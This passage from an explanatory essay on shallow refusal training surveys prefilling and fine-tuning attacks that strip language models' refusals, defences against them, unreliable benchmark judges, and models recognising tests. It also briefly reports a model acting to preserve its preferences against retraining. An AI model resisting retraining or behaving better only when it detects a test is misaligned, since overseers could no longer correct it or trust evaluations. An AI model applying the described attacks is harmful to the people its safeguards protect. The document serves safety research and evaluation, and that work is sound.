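The damaged model still responded to the old direction for honesty. But the adjustment raised its score on an honesty test to at least 74.6%, well above the undamaged model's 56.3%. The adjustment therefore probably did more than uncover what was already there, so this is weak evidence that the earlier trait had survived intact.

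Researchers have also seen a model act to preserve its trained preferences when it expected to be retrained. It may have valued those preferences, or it may have been portraying a character who would resist retraining.

The idea of a weak value can be made to fit almost any result. If a refusal disappears after ten examples, the value was weak, and if it disappears after five, the value was weaker, so no result would show that the value was never there. Recognising harm isn't enough to show that a model holds a value, because a detector can recognise harm without any tendency to prevent it. Being able to relearn refusals quickly isn't enough either, because habits also come back quickly.

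To show that a model has a weak concern about harm and not just a habit of refusing, we need a prediction that distinguishes the two. A weak concern might give way more easily when the harm is small, in which case refusals of the most dangerous requests should last longest. The results of ordinary fine-tuning don't clearly fit this prediction, because the refusals that weakened most covered a mixture of serious and fairly mild harms.

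### Does the question make sense?

Some people would reject the whole dispute. Millière mentions, without adopting it, the view that moral values require beliefs, desires, intentions, agency or self-awareness, and that language models plausibly lack these. If so, calling a model's values shallow is as mistaken as calling them deep, and removing its refusals doesn't show that it has lost any values.

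This view is attractive because safety researchers would lose very little by dropping the word "values". They could still ask how often a model gives harmful help, under which conditions and after what training. Millière defines alignment in terms of behaviour partly for this reason.

But the view depends on one of the more demanding accounts of what it means to hold a value. Without deciding whether a model is conscious, researchers can test whether it chooses consistently, responds to the harm in a request and weighs that harm against the benefits. They would still need a word to distinguish a model that declines because of what its answer would do from one that declines because of how the request looks. The two would behave differently when a dangerous request looks innocent.

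If the question of whether something holds values doesn't apply to language models, then easily removed refusals can't show that a model lacks values, because no result could have shown that it had any.

### What shallow refusals rule out

For the models of 2023, prefilling rules out the specific claim that avoiding harm reliably governed everything they wrote. When someone started a harmful answer for Llama 2's chat model, the model continued it more than half the time. On the consistent-choice account, it therefore didn't strongly value avoiding harmful help. On the other accounts, it would be hard to explain why a strong value had so little effect.

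If fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, whatever produced them wasn't firmly established, but it could have been either a habit or a weakly held value. A habit is the simpler explanation, since ordinary refusal training is enough to produce one. But 1a3orn's experiments suggest that a model can also refuse because of views it has learned, so how a model was trained should affect how likely each explanation is.

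Neither method provides much evidence about values other than avoiding harmful help. A model that no longer refuses may still give honest answers and sensible medical advice to someone who asks an innocent question. Concluding that it has no values at all would require testing that conduct too, and Betley and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of it would remain.

Refusals that were harder to remove wouldn't prove that a model holds values. Engineers might one day build a model whose refusals withstand every prefilled opening and any amount of retraining. That would be very useful, but a bank vault also keeps robbers out however they approach it, without holding any values.

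## Do newer training and testing methods give better evidence of harmlessness?

Newer methods do give better evidence, though mostly for narrower claims than "this model is harmless". Developers can now train a model to abandon a harmful answer it has already begun, and testers can measure what a model does after someone deliberately removes its refusals. The meaning of a good result depends on what the developer changed. Some methods strengthen a model's tendency to avoid giving harmful help, some leave it unable to give that help, and others only make it harder for attackers to reach the controls they need.

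### Teaching a model to stop partway

To make refusals less shallow, Qi and colleagues made the kind of example that ordinary safety data lacks, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Each of these *safety recovery examples* combines a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. Training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

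which teaches the model to refuse even after *k* harmful tokens. Half the time *k* was zero, giving an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The results read oddly, because the answer breaks off in the middle of a dangerous instruction and starts to apologise.

The researchers further trained Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on 256 of these examples. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep answering such requests normally. The table gives the attack success rates on their usual harmful requests.

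| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding text found by a search program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling answers under many settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement against prefilling is the least surprising, because the training included recovering from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. The last two rows are better evidence of a stronger disposition, since the training included neither attack. The model lost little general ability. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

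Recovery training was less effective at making refusals persist through further fine-tuning. The new model lost fewer refusals than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it comply with harmful requests.

*ShallowDefend* starts from the same diagnosis but takes the opposite approach. If the opening of an answer largely settles the rest, the model can use the opening to decide how to respond. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then a reply. Training rewarded the correct label in the last turn of long conversations, where the attacker asks for what they want.

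On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for a Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. But on one set of harmless requests that look risky, refusals also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% for the Llama model and from 15.6% to 56.8% for the Qwen model. Forcing the label to "refuse" made every reply safe even before training, so an attacker who could write the start of the answer would presumably try forcing the other label.

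### Protecting the first few tokens

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening of an answer. It multiplies the usual push towards making token *t* more probable by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + R_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

*R*<sub>*t*</sub> is how many times more probable the token has become since fine-tuning began, and β<sub>*t*</sub> sets how strict the limit is. At the start *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The researchers set β<sub>*t*</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight falls to about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens, but only to about 0.89 if it comes later. Fine-tuning can therefore change the body of an answer while its opening stays close to the original.

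After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama 2's chat model was 88.9% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the limit. With the obedience examples, the rates were 79.5% and 8.1%. Models trained with the limit learned useful tasks almost as well as those trained without it. Llama 2's largest drop was in school mathematics, where it answered 37.4% of problems correctly instead of 41.7%.

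These effects are large, but the limit protects a model only when whoever runs the training applies it. Qi and colleagues suggest it for commercial fine-tuning services, where the company controls the training method. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train without it. The limit therefore restricts access but leaves the model's refusals as shallow as before. The experiment adds to the evidence that they are shallow, since strictly protecting five tokens was enough to preserve most of them.

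### Training on reasons for refusing

A model that has learned why a request is harmful might recognise the same harm in an unfamiliar form. Developers have started to train for this. OpenAI has trained models to reason about safety rules, and Anthropic explains its rules to Claude. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested the idea on three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They used three methods to train each one to refuse. In imitation training, the model copied written answers. In reasoning training, each answer followed a written explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. In preference training, the model learned to favour the better of two answers.

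The first figure in each cell is the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that succeeded. The second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Base model | Imitation | Reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
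| Qwen3 | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Training on reasons made the models, particularly Gemma, much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but it barely helped against these disguised attacks. On a second test, with 420 prompts covering direct requests and six kinds of attack, it cut Llama's failures from 34.3% to 6.7%, but preference training cut them further, to 1.2%.

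The researchers also looked at how the models produced their refusals. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they found a refusal direction at each one. In all three models, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers after imitation or preference training but rose gradually after reasoning training.

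Training on reasons therefore produced a distinct kind of refusal, which is some evidence that how a model learns to refuse matters as well as how often it refuses. But these refusals aren't necessarily deeper, because the model may have learned to write an explanation and let its wording decide the answer. A model can also write down a safety concern and then ignore it, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The models with more conventional refusals were also mostly harder to attack.

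Nguyen and colleagues concluded that no method achieved all three of their goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, safety that can be adjusted without harming other abilities, and behaviour that small targeted edits can correct. For instance, pushing Llama strongly along the refusal direction reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions to between zero and 4%, whichever training it had received.

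Preference training used a different and smaller set of prompts, so the data may explain part of its advantage in this comparison. One trained model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts between two supposedly identical runs. The attacks used disguised prompts, so the results don't show whether any of these refusals would persist after fine-tuning.

### Leaving the knowledge out

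A developer can also remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, from a model's training data. If this works, the model can't supply the missing details however its answer begins, so its refusal rate matters much less. Some of the models Quan and colleagues tested were safe in this way only because they were bad at biology.

Removal also makes fine-tuning less useful to an attacker, since a few examples can unlock only what the model already knows. An attacker may still be able to supply the missing information, though this takes more data and expertise, or may let the model search the web. Removal is less suited to harms such as fraudulent emails, which a model can write without training on specialist texts. No developer could remove that ability without ruining the model's ordinary writing.

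Developers need to test any protection against fine-tuning by having someone try to defeat it with fine-tuning, because surviving routine customisation is weak evidence that the protection would withstand an attacker.

### HarmBench and its judges

In early 2024, researchers who built automated attacks were using at least nine different test set-ups, so nobody could tell which attacks or defences worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common set-up with 510 harmful behaviours. It reserves 410 of them for final testing, so that nobody can tune an attack or a defence on them. It also fixes the length of the answers and the classifiers that judge them. With the phrase matching that earlier studies used to judge answers, changing the length alone could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%.

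Mazeika and colleagues checked their classifiers on difficult cases, including ones where the model refuses at first and then carries out the request. They then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. This counts against the idea, suggested by Anthropic's 2022 abstract, that making assistants larger would be enough to make them harder to attack.

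A HarmBench result is much better evidence of harmlessness than a refusal rate on plainly worded requests, because many of its attacks adapt to the model being tested. But the benchmark takes only the model's most probable answer to each prompt, so it misses failures that appear when someone makes the same request thousands of times. Newer benchmarks such as JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench serve a similar purpose, and others cover long conversations. Researchers have mostly used these alongside HarmBench rather than in place of it, and several studies from 2026 still use its requests.

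The most serious recent criticism concerns the automatic judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used judges, including HarmBench's own classifier, against human labels for 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open models attacked with 100 HarmBench requests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

That figure applies to hard cases. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The study therefore can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms.

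Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful, so it often finds the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. The researchers propose a correction:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{reported rate} \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{judged harmful})$$

If a judge marks an attack as successful on 80% of requests but only half of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected success rate is 40%. This correction can only lower the rate, because it doesn't count harmful answers that the judge missed.

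Judges make that mistake too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 finding that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with that weakness would most favor the kind of opening that shallow refusal training produces. Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success rates with LlamaGuard-3, one of the four judges in the study, so small differences in those rates between their training methods may not be real.

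The researchers suggest counting a request as broken only if it produces several flagged answers. They have also released a set of requests that are easier to judge, which should give more consistent results but cover a narrower range of harms. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be much harder to judge than explicit violence.

Examining a model's internal activations can also reduce the dependence on judges. *RAS* compares a model's activations on harmful requests with those of a trusted version of the same model and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. Across 18 altered versions of three models, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with measured safety. Computing it is much faster than generating and judging answers, so it could help a company notice that a customised model has stopped refusing harmful requests. But the score still needs judged answers to set its scale, and the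 activations can be misleading. One model gave harmful answers to 93.9% of harmful requests even though its activations on them still leaned slightly towards refusal. *RAS* warns against reading the score as a probability of safety.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it followed its own 2024 advice and tested versions it had fine-tuned to be dangerous. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these versions simulated what an attacker might do, and OpenAI did not release them.

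In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) went beyond removing refusals and tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

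The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level, and the results contributed to the release decision.

Unlike a refusal rate, this test measures how much harm the model could do once its refusals are gone, so shallow alignment can't undermine the result. It doesn't show that the model has any disposition to avoid harm. The result also depends on how good the testers are. OpenAI had excellent training tools, which makes the result more convincing, but attackers could still find a better method or better data later, when nobody can recall the weights.

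A company can reasonably argue that its release adds little danger if a similar open model is already available. But if every company argues this in turn, the danger can rise substantially through steps that each look small.

Closed models can go through similar tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions for dangerous abilities, including some without harmlessness training, and based its assessment on the highest score from any version.

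Worst-case tests matter more as open models improve. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, an ability that a company now restricts with refusals, filters and account bans will probably soon exist in a model that anyone can retrain.

### What closing an interface changes

In 2025, Anthropic still recommended that API customers write the start of Claude's answers. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* advised them that "a little prefilling goes a long way". Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from new models, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. For these and later models, the API returns an error if a request ends with a partly written answer for Claude to continue.

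The reason given in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is that the models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary. The guide suggests a replacement for each common use. For getting around unnecessary refusals, it recommends just asking clearly, because Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse. Anthropic may also have had safety in mind, but the guide doesn't mention it.

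The change protects people because customers can no longer use this method on the newer models, but it doesn't alter the models' parameters. A model that would have continued a half-written robbery plan before the change would still do so afterwards if someone could prefill the plan in its answer. Inside Anthropic, the AI system that audits Claude Opus 4.6 may still prefill partial answers, and Anthropic instructs the scoring model not to count the resulting behaviour as an opportunity for real misuse.

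That is a sensible way to assess a product, but the wrong way to assess what the model is disposed to do or what would happen if someone stole its weights. The restriction also deprives outside researchers of one of the easiest ways to check whether a model's refusals are shallow.

Earlier models still accept prefilled answers, and the same guide lists one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, as current. Customers can also still make up complete answers and insert them as Claude's earlier turns in a conversation. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 resisted attacks of this kind slightly better than its predecessor.

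### When the model can tell that it is a test

Anthropic's audits also vary the circumstances much more than the 2022 tests did. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the user, simulates software tools, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. It ran about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6, starting from roughly 770 written scenarios. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 well aligned overall, with the fewest unnecessary refusals of the Claude models it compared.

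The audits still found gaps in how broadly the model's refusals generalised. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs, but occasionally answered equivalent requests written in specialised scientific language. In a small trial where it operated ordinary office software, it put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training is probably less effective in that setting. Both failures are examples of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, and a test limited to plain requests in a chat window would have missed them.

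The scores can hide differences in how often and how badly a model misbehaves. Anthropic points out that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. It therefore also published charts that show frequency and severity separately. Anthropic also acknowledges that around 100,000 queries will certainly miss some very rare failures.

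A harder problem is that the model may recognise the test. Analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, so the fact that it mentioned this possibility less often than its predecessor may not be an improvement. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

Even a modest difference in behaviour can distort a high refusal rate. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test requests as tests and refuses 99.9% of those, but refuses only 97% of the requests that it takes to be real. The measured refusal rate is

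$$0.6 \times 0.999 + 0.4 \times 0.97 \approx 0.987$$

so the test reports a failure rate of about 1.3%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the true failure rate there is 3%, more than twice as high.

Researchers can try to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by altering the model. Anthropic identified activations in Claude Opus 4.6 associated with this recognition, suppressed them and repeated some of its audits. It estimated that recognising tests may modestly reduce bad behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It expected Opus 4.6 to look only slightly worse without that recognition than it had in the audits, and still substantially better than Claude Opus 4.1.

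This estimate is somewhat reassuring, and a refusal rate alone could not have provided it. But it is too low if the model can also recognise tests through activations that the suppression missed. Comparing the audits with records of real use would be a useful check, since real use involves no test to recognise.
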